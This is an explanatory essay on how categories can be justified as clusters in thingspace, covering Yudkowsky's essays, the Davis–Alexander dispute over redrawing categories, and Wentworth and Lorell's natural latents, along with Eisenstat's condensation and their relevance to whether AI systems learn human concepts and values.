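Even with the axes settled, a category can be dense and useless. If you recorded the exact shape of every human you had ever met and defined "human" as anything with one of those shapes, your boundary would enclose only tiny, extremely dense spots, and the next person you met would fall outside it. Socrates was not shaped exactly like anyone who had died of hemlock before him, so you could not have used such a category to predict that hemlock would kill him.

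*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* therefore amends the rule to say that the boundaries must be *simple*. Its example, adapted from a textbook by Tom Mitchell, is a program that learns which days are good for tennis. A day has one of three kinds of sky and one of two values each for temperature, humidity and wind, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible days. One simple kind of rule either requires a particular value for each attribute or leaves that attribute open, as in "warm and humid, with any sky and any wind". There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 such rules, or 109 with the rule that rejects every day. But any set of days is a possible concept, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible concepts.

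A program that considered all 16.8 million concepts could never generalize. After it had seen 23 of the 24 days, exactly two concepts would still fit, one that included the last day and one that excluded it. If the program considered only the 109 simple rules, each example might rule out about half of those remaining, so seven examples could be enough. The gap widens quickly as attributes are added. For things with 40 yes-or-no attributes, about 64 examples could pick out the right simple rule, while a program that considered every concept would need more than a trillion.

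The drawback is that the right rule may not be on the list. "Sunny or warm" is an ordinary idea, but none of the 109 rules expresses it. A language with the word "or" would make it simple, just as words for the sum and the difference would make different boundaries simple in the Gaussian example. The amendment rules out absurd categories, but it still depends on which properties and combinations a language makes easy to express.

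Yudkowsky also admits that his criterion is "a bit chicken-and-eggish". Nobody can judge how dense a region is without first dividing things up a little. Someone who already knew the full probability distribution could make every inference from it without needing boundaries.

Neither problem seems fatal. Clustering programs often start with a rough guess at the groups, work out what each group is like, reassign the members and repeat. This usually improves on the guess, although different guesses can lead to different answers. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), the blogger Zack Davis gives a practical reason for having boundaries at all. In his imaginary factory, objects vary in blueness and egg-shapedness, each on an eight-point scale, and may or may not contain the metal vanadium. A full table of the combinations has 128 probabilities. But nearly all the objects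 are either "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and contain vanadium, or "rubes", which are red cubes without any. A model with those two categories and a third for oddities needs only 57 numbers, and the difference grows rapidly as the number of properties increases.

Yudkowsky also objects that, with so many possible concepts, proposing "wiggin" for no reason is like a detective naming a random citizen as a murder suspect. One reader replied that anyone who coins a word presumably has *some* reason, even a very weak one.

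### Spargs

A reader called Ben Jones gave a better reason. Suppose he collects vanadium, and can carry only rocks below a certain size back to his extraction facility. Size and vanadium content are unrelated. He still finds it convenient to call small rocks that contain vanadium "Spargs", so he can say he found five Spargs today. Is "Sparg" a lie?

The category appears to fail both of Yudkowsky's tests, since neither property predicts the other and together they don't predict anything else about the rock. A second reader said Yudkowsky was neglecting usefulness, which can be a reason to group things whatever their probabilities. Someone who likes red flowers might reasonably want a word for them.

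Yudkowsky answered that the relevant properties need not be physical properties of the rock itself. If he watched Jones returning to the facility, he would notice that the rocks were small and contained vanadium far more often than rocks in general. "Sparg" therefore does predict something, namely what Jones does with a rock. (Jones had said that he tested the rocks only after carrying them back, so strictly the pattern would appear among the rocks he kept.)

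This justifies the word, but it makes the criterion much easier to satisfy. If a casting director needs a green-eyed, black-haired actor, then wiggins are unusually likely to get an audition, and "wiggin" becomes a good word in that office. Almost any category that people act on will predict their actions. Another reader replied more bluntly that predicting properties is only one purpose of words. The tiger example also shows this, as a tiger's name should be short because a slow warning is dangerous.

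### Whales and Solomon's ministries

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, took the argument from purposes much further in *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a time traveler telling King Solomon that a whale is not a *dag* (fish) but a *behemah* (a land animal, which the traveler takes to mean "mammal"). The traveler brings up genes and the whale's tiny hairs, but Solomon wants to know which ministry should handle whale oil. The Ministry of Dag is on the coast and has ships, while the Ministry of Behemah is inland and has hunters on horseback, so for Solomon's purposes a whale is plainly a dag.

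Alexander argues that there are facts about whether whales have fins, hair or lungs, but no further fact about whether they are fish. Most animals have either all the typical features of a fish or all those of a mammal, so the question never comes up. When an animal has some of each, people have to choose a tiebreaker. Biologists chose ancestry, and Solomon could choose habitat. Alexander compares this to drawing a border between Israel and Palestine, where giving Tel Aviv to Palestine would be a terrible decision but not a factual error. Likewise, a category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids would not be false, but it would be stupid because it would serve nobody's goals.

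Alexander then applies this to transgender people. Many people treat the Y chromosome as the tiebreaker between men and women. But people with complete androgen insensitivity have a Y chromosome and a typically female body, and Alexander expects that most people would still classify them as women. Transgender advocates propose using self-identification instead. Alexander, who had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to a psychiatric hospital, argues that no rule of rationality forbids a slightly odd boundary if it can save someone's life, and that ordinary decency gives good reasons to adopt it.

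Davis objected in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019), using dolphins as his example. Yudkowsky had called putting dolphins on a list of fish a nitwit game, and Davis concedes that this was too quick. Dolphins cluster with fish in body shape, fins and habitat, but with mammals on many other properties. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins. But someone who classed dolphins as fish and reasoned from that would wrongly conclude that they lay eggs, as most fish do.

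Ancestry is a useful tiebreaker because relatives inherit so many traits together, but it doesn't give a neat answer about fish either. In 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, pointed out that mammals are fish too on a strictly genealogical definition. Davis responded in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. Soares largely agreed with Davis's counterpoints, but still warned that people who offer to refine your concepts sometimes want to steal them. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher John Dupré argues that scientists could not have discovered what a fish is. He thinks the only reason whales are no longer fish is that almost all educated people are now confident they aren't.

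So far, Davis and Alexander could mostly agree. Davis's stronger argument is that people who redraw a category without changing what they care about either change only their vocabulary or make their predictions worse. Suppose people call the things that cluster around (1, 2, 3) Foos, and equally many other things cluster around (2, 4, 6). Someone decides to call both groups Foos, then sees a thing whose first coordinate is 2 and predicts that the others are 4 and 6. The prediction is good, but it comes from the old categories. If they really used the new one, they would predict the averages for all Foos, 3 and 4.5.

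This is why Davis rejects the comparison with national borders. Nobody uses a country's border to estimate a place's longitude from its latitude, but people routinely use categories to infer one property from another, so changing a category's boundary changes their predictions.

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* reintroduces the distance metric to compare boundaries. Suppose a number from 1 to 8 is chosen at random. Learning whether it is odd or even gives you one bit, and so does learning whether it is above or below 4.5. But learning whether it is odd or even reduces the expected squared error of your best guess only from 5.25 to 5, while learning whether it is above or below 4.5 reduces it to 1.25. Mutual information alone can't distinguish the two, so a preference for "high" and "low" has to come from caring about how close your guess is. Someone dividing numbered players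 into two teams might prefer "odd" and "even".

In the factory, telling someone whether an object is a blegg, a rube or neither cuts their expected squared error from 13.63 to 1.38. A gerrymandered version of the same labels cuts it only to 4.12. Davis imagines an engineer who would choose the worse labels for profit. The engineer programs the sorting machine and has a stake in the supplier, which earns $2 for each blegg and $1 for each rube, so counting a few more objects as bleggs makes money. Davis thinks unnatural categories usually come from motives like this, and that using them amounts to deceiving others or oneself.

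Flattering job titles are a milder case. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a low title, and one-third have high pay and a high title. The title then carries 0.918 bits of information about pay. If employers give high titles to half of the badly paid workers, the information falls to 0.252 bits. Some of the workers may be happier, but everyone else has lost most of the information about pay that they could get from a title.

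### What remains in dispute

Both writers accept that purposes determine which properties matter. Davis's example is "poison". A chemist with no interest in humans would see no reason to group cyanide with hemlock. The theobromine in chocolate is harmless to people in normal amounts but can kill a dog. Poisons are scattered in a space of chemical properties but close together in a space of effects on human health. Both writers would also reject the category of herring, dragonflies and asteroids.

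Davis and Alexander disagree about whether the effects of using a word can be a good reason to change what it covers. Davis thinks it is fine to leave mountains off a political map, which has a different purpose from a geographic one, but not to leave Everest off a geographic map because your sister died climbing it. Alexander puts much more weight on the effects, because the facts about each whale or person remain available whatever we call them.

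One reader asked Davis to imagine a device that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fireplace. People who are equally happy with the device, a gas fire or a wood fire might call all three "fireplaces" when talking to an architect, without deceiving anyone. Davis agreed, provided that people care about the experience and not the heat. But he thought they should not adopt the definition just to keep a friend who manufactures the device from being sad. The reader replied that people could also care about pleasing a friend. It is hard to see a principled reason to exclude that purpose, especially since Yudkowsky allowed "Sparg" because of what one man does with rocks.

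The word "deception" also seems too strong for some of these cases. In another of Davis's examples, a seller delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones, but the receipt lists 60 gold and 20 silver because the seller counts silver bars with odd serial numbers as gold. Davis argues that a buyer who knows this is in the same position as someone dealing with a seller known to lie a third of the time about gold. A reader objected that a seller who is open about the definition isn't lying. The informed buyer forms no false belief but does lose information. A label using the usual definition would provide 1 bit of information about a bar's metal, and this one provides only about 0.31. A buyer who assumes the usual definition is much worse off, expecting 60 gold bars and getting 40.

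Whether a redrawn category misleads anyone therefore depends on what listeners expect the word to mean, which is an empirical question. Davis accepts that the benefits of redrawing a category can outweigh the lost information. He says a generous definition of "meat" might be the right choice if it led people to eat substitutes and spared animals great suffering. But he claims that people's inferences from the word would still be less accurate.

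## From clusters to natural abstractions

Yudkowsky's March 2008 essay *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes* describes how people infer a thing's other properties from its category. It treats the category as a hidden variable that explains the correlations between its members' properties. Later researchers have built on this idea to ask whether different minds, human or artificial, will find the same hidden variables.

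### A category as a hidden variable

Yudkowsky returns to his systems X and Y, which are always both odd or both even and have 1 bit of mutual information. He adds a third variable, Z, which is simply whether the pair is odd or even. Z has an entropy of 1 bit and shares that bit with both X and Y. It might seem that we could find the entropy of all three by adding their separate entropies and subtracting the bit that each pair shares:

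3 + 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 3.

But the right answer is 4 bits, because Z adds no new states to the 16 that X and Y already had. The sum subtracts one bit too many, since the information X gives about Y is the same information Z gives about Y. The last term should be I(X;Y|Z), the information X gives about Y when we already know Z, which is zero. If you know that the pair is even, learning that Y is in state 4 doesn't help you guess whether X is in state 2, 4, 6 or 8. X and Y are therefore conditionally independent given Z or, equivalently, Z screens off X from Y.

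Yudkowsky suggests that "human" plays the same role for five properties: speaking a language, having two arms and ten digits, wearing clothes, being vulnerable to hemlock and having red blood. Each is evidence for the others, and none of them screens off the rest. For example, something that talks but wears no clothes might be a human nudist, so its speech is still evidence that it has red blood. But once you know that Nude Nellie is human, her nudity doesn't make her any less likely to talk. Similarly, Fred, a human who lost a finger, is no more likely than anyone else to be a nudist.

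You can therefore use the category to predict one trait from another. Suppose 1% of the things you meet are human, 90% of humans talk, and 0.1% of other things do. Hearing a thing talk raises the probability that it is human from 1% to about 90%. If hemlock poisons all humans and, for simplicity, nothing else, the probability that hemlock would poison this thing is also about 90%, and you can work this out without a separate rule linking speech to hemlock.

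Statisticians call this method naive Bayes because it assumes that properties are independent within a category, which is rarely quite true. Suppose 5% of humans are babies who can neither talk nor walk, and everyone else can do both. Naive Bayes predicts that only 0.25% of humans can do neither, a twentieth of the true figure. This departure from independence justifies the word "baby", just as the same kind of departure justified a new word earlier.

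### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If the world really contains such hidden variables, very different minds might find the same ones, which is the idea behind John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. In slides for a talk, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one part of the world that matters far away. Someone across the room from a machine can use information about how fast a gear is turning, but not about how each atom in it is jiggling. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries like this, and that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same ones.

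Wentworth's main argument for it comes from language. There are far too many possible concepts for anyone to pick out "dog" from labeled examples alone, yet children typically learn the word from one to five examples. They must already have noticed dogs as a likely thing for a word to mean. The adults who taught them must have too, even though they had seen different dogs. One reader pointed out that a child who already has concepts of animals, eyes and legs needs to learn only a few more differences. That explains why the child can learn so quickly, but not where the earlier concepts came from.

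The argument is good evidence that humans converge. It is weaker evidence about other minds, since humans also have similar brains, senses and needs.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), by Wentworth and David Lorell, makes the hypothesis more precise. In its opening example, Alice draws random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones. Bob adds purple lines of his own. Someone who has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's should remember the green lines and forget the rest.

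The green lines are a natural latent of the two pictures because they meet two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the pictures are independent given the green lines. The second, redundancy, is that you can recover the latent while ignoring any one part of the system. When there are only two parts, you must be able to recover the latent from either part alone, as you can from either picture here.

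The parity of Yudkowsky's X and Y, meaning whether they are odd or even, is an exact natural latent. X and Y are independent given their parity, and either one is enough to determine it. Such cases are rare, because two parts have an exact natural latent only if each part determines some shared fact with certainty and the parts are independent given that fact. Yudkowsky's less tidy pair of systems, one with four states and the other with two, has no such fact. All eight combinations can occur, so neither system's state rules out any state of the other. But their mutual information is only 0.04 bits, so even a latent with no content comes within 0.04 bits of meeting the conditions.

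Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias have no natural latent, even approximately. The flips are independent given the bias, but one or two flips can't reveal it. With a thousand flips in two batches of 500, each batch gives a good estimate, so the bias is approximately a natural latent of the batches.

The ketchup case shows why the exact form of redundancy matters. No single property gives any information about another, so a latent that had to be recoverable from each property alone could carry no information. But any two properties determine the third, so the person's full combination of eyes, hair and taste meets the weaker condition that the latent can be recovered when any one property is missing.

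Neither condition for redundancy seems right for everyday objects. A commenter pointed out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog. Wentworth agreed that the strict condition is too strong, but thought the other was too weak, since we could lose far more than one atom and still recognize the dog. He and Lorell have looked for an intermediate condition, such as being able to recover the latent from most random samples of 2% of the atoms.

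### Clusters without fixed axes

Wentworth and Lorell use these conditions to answer the question of which axes thingspace should have. You can recognize a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome. Clustering animals by either their genomes or a wide range of visible features would give you a dog cluster. Wentworth and Lorell therefore propose looking for clusters that hardly depend on which axes you choose, as long as the axes are many and varied.

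Whether a particular animal is a dog is a natural latent over that animal's properties, because many of those properties reveal it and many are roughly independent given that the animal is a dog. The general statistics of dogs, such as how many legs they usually have, are a natural latent over the dogs themselves. Any large random sample of dogs gives about the same statistics, although a sample of one three-legged dog would be misleading.

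This is Yudkowsky's chicken-and-egg problem again, since the statistics depend on which animals count as dogs, and which animals count as dogs depends on the statistics. Wentworth and Lorell reply that clustering programs handle the same circularity. A commenter still objected that knowing to look at fur and barking already requires some idea of what dogs are like.

Wentworth answered that two definitions can refer to each other without being empty. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are equivalent, so they don't determine x and y. But x = 2y and y = x − 3 have exactly one solution, x = 6 and y = 3. The equations for a cluster's members and its statistics are like this second pair, though they may have several solutions.

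That answers the charge of circularity, but Wentworth conceded that the choice of axes is a separate problem. Insensitivity to the axes helps with dogs, whose properties overlap so much, but not with Goodman's universe of two ducklings and a cygnet, where an unrestricted list of properties leaves no clusters. Someone still has to decide what counts as a reasonable variety of axes. The test also counts against "Sparg", however useful the word is to the one man who uses it, because it depends only on a rock's size, its vanadium and what he does with it.

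The same essay bears on the dispute about redrawing categories. If minivans and pickup trucks form two clusters, manufacturers can create a third by building enough intermediate vehicles. People can likewise change laws, but an observer can't change them by deciding to view the same police and courts differently. People can therefore invent a category and make it natural, provided they change the world to match it.

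### When two minds can translate

The main theorem appears in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable must satisfy mediation, meaning it accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's variable, whatever it is, determines the value of hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

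To prove this, suppose Alice's latent is natural, so its value can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. The two computed values always agree, but they are also independent given Bob's variable, because X₁ and X₂ are. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Bob's variable must fix the value of Alice's latent. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent can be recovered from any variable that satisfies mediation. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since either satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each alone, which is the redundancy condition.

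In general, the theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. If Alice tracks only parity and Bob tracks the full state of X, Bob can work out what Alice means by "odd", but Alice can't work out which odd state Bob means. If both use natural latents, each can translate the other's. The theorem doesn't show that a mind will use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell think limited memory would push a mind toward them, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that satisfies mediation.

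*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024) had tested an approximate version on real data, using four measurements of each of about 150 iris flowers. The test treated two runs of a standard clustering program, from different starting points, as two agents and checked how well one agent's cluster labels predicted the other's.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the label | 1.570 bits | 1.571 bits |
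| Maximum mismatch, from the theory | 0.366 bits | 0.444 bits |
| Measured mismatch | 0.222 bits | 0.222 bits |

The mismatch is the uncertainty that remains about one run's label after seeing the other's, so each label left about 14% of the other's entropy unexplained. The theoretical limits come from adding how much each label depends on any single measurement to how uncertain the labels are when all four are available. In both runs, dropping the fourth measurement had the worst effect.

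The calculation assumes that both agents use the same axes and predict new flowers identically. The second assumption was not exactly true here, and Wentworth and Lorell didn't know how to allow for the difference. The program also treats the measurements as independent within each cluster, so mediation holds in its model whether or not it holds in real flowers. Two runs of one program on the same flowers are also much more alike than a human and a machine. The test shows that the theory can produce limits tight enough to be informative, but it provides little evidence about whether different minds converge.

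### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation reaches a similar result through efficient codes, which connects that result to Yudkowsky's first essay. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by imagining clerks at an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once. Each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

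Yudkowsky's X and Y show how this differs from ordinary compression. Suppose visitors may ask for the state of X, the state of Y or both:

| Notebooks | X only | Y only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything (4 bits) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One for X (3 bits), one for Y (2 bits) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Parity (1 bit), rest of X (2 bits), rest of Y (1 bit) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first arrangement is good enough if total length alone matters, but only the third achieves the minimum in every column, by giving the natural latent its own notebook. Eisenstat proved that any two arrangements close enough to the minimum must contain approximately corresponding information. People who organize the same facts efficiently for answering the same questions should therefore be able to translate each other's concepts.

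The minimum is not always achievable. In the ketchup case, no two answers share any information, so there is nothing to put in a shared notebook. With three separate notebooks, answering a visitor who asks about everything takes 3 bits, though the answers contain only 2 bits of information. Demski also notes that the theory leaves out the amount of computation required, and that its rules about tags and simultaneous questions are hard to justify except by their results.

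Translation can also be looser than word for word. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path that moves up or down by chance at each step. Two people might summarize it by recording its position at different moments. Their records don't match, but a few of one person's records nearly determine each of the other's. Eisenstat is still looking for less artificial examples of good condensation.

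### Do AI models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think that modern neural networks largely converge on similar internal representations. They cite a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, and note that engineers can often merge separately fine-tuned models into one that works. Merging is weak evidence, because such models usually start from the same base model and so share most of their training.

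There is also evidence against the idea that different minds learn the same concepts. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same small mathematical tasks with the data in the same order, have learned different internal representations. Image classifiers have tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape. Wentworth attributes this partly to their architecture, which favors repeating patterns. If so, a mind's design can affect its concepts even when the world it learns from stays the same.

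Agreement among models would not settle the matter either, because models learn from text that people wrote and photographs that people chose to take. They could be learning human categories from that data. A better test would use data that nobody had already sorted or described.

### The choice of parts

Three researchers who reviewed Wentworth's theory in 2023 agreed that whether minds converge is an important question, but thought he had overstated how much the mathematics established. One objection concerns how to divide the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information. But physicists can equally well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles, and in the reviewers' example those quantities share no information. Rotating the axes of thingspace raises the same problem.

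Wentworth replied that the right division is by space and time, because nearby things interact more directly than distant ones. How we describe each small region then makes no difference, just as stretching an axis left mutual information unchanged. One reviewer remained doubtful, because a center of mass combines information from many places and is still a reasonable thing to measure. Even if Wentworth is right about particles, it is unclear how his answer applies to properties such as a taste for ketchup.

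The reviewers also objected that information theory doesn't account for how hard a translation is to compute. Bob's variable might determine Alice's only through a calculation no computer could finish, as with a good cipher, and hers would still be a function of his under the theorem. Wentworth accepted this criticism and said he was working on the problem.

### Categories that depend on values

Yudkowsky had already argued that some human categories would be hard for another mind to find. In *Unnatural Categories* (August 2008), he discusses categories that people draw according to what matters to them. One example is "alive", as applied to Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to remove her feeding tube. Doctors could have described her condition in complete detail without ending the argument, because people were asking how they should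 treat her. Yudkowsky thinks such categories are partly why new technology creates moral dilemmas, and why it is hard to teach morality to a computer.

*Magical Categories*, from the same day, is about computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to use smiling faces in training an AI to make people happy. Yudkowsky had warned that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and could not make that mistake.

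Yudkowsky answered a similar objection in the comments. He agreed that the machine would distinguish a molecular smiley from a human smile, but said it would also classify the smile of someone with a badly burned face as unusual. It couldn't infer from either difference which unusual cases its makers would want to include. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an item for sale. All three categories may be natural, so pointing at an apple doesn't settle which one you mean.

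Even complete convergence would therefore not be enough to convey human values. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* argued that if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and someone searching inside an AI for the first could easily find the second.

Wentworth accepts part of this. He distinguishes the things people care about from human values themselves. In one discussion, he gave a probability of at least 85% that the hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He was less sure that human values are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

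Yudkowsky has since told Wentworth that he expects particular trouble with human values and with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He considers both "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on what happens inside the mind that uses them as well as on facts about the environment. He thinks most people miss this and assume the boundary is out in the world. He allowed that a concept as general as "easy to understand" might have a counterpart in an AI.
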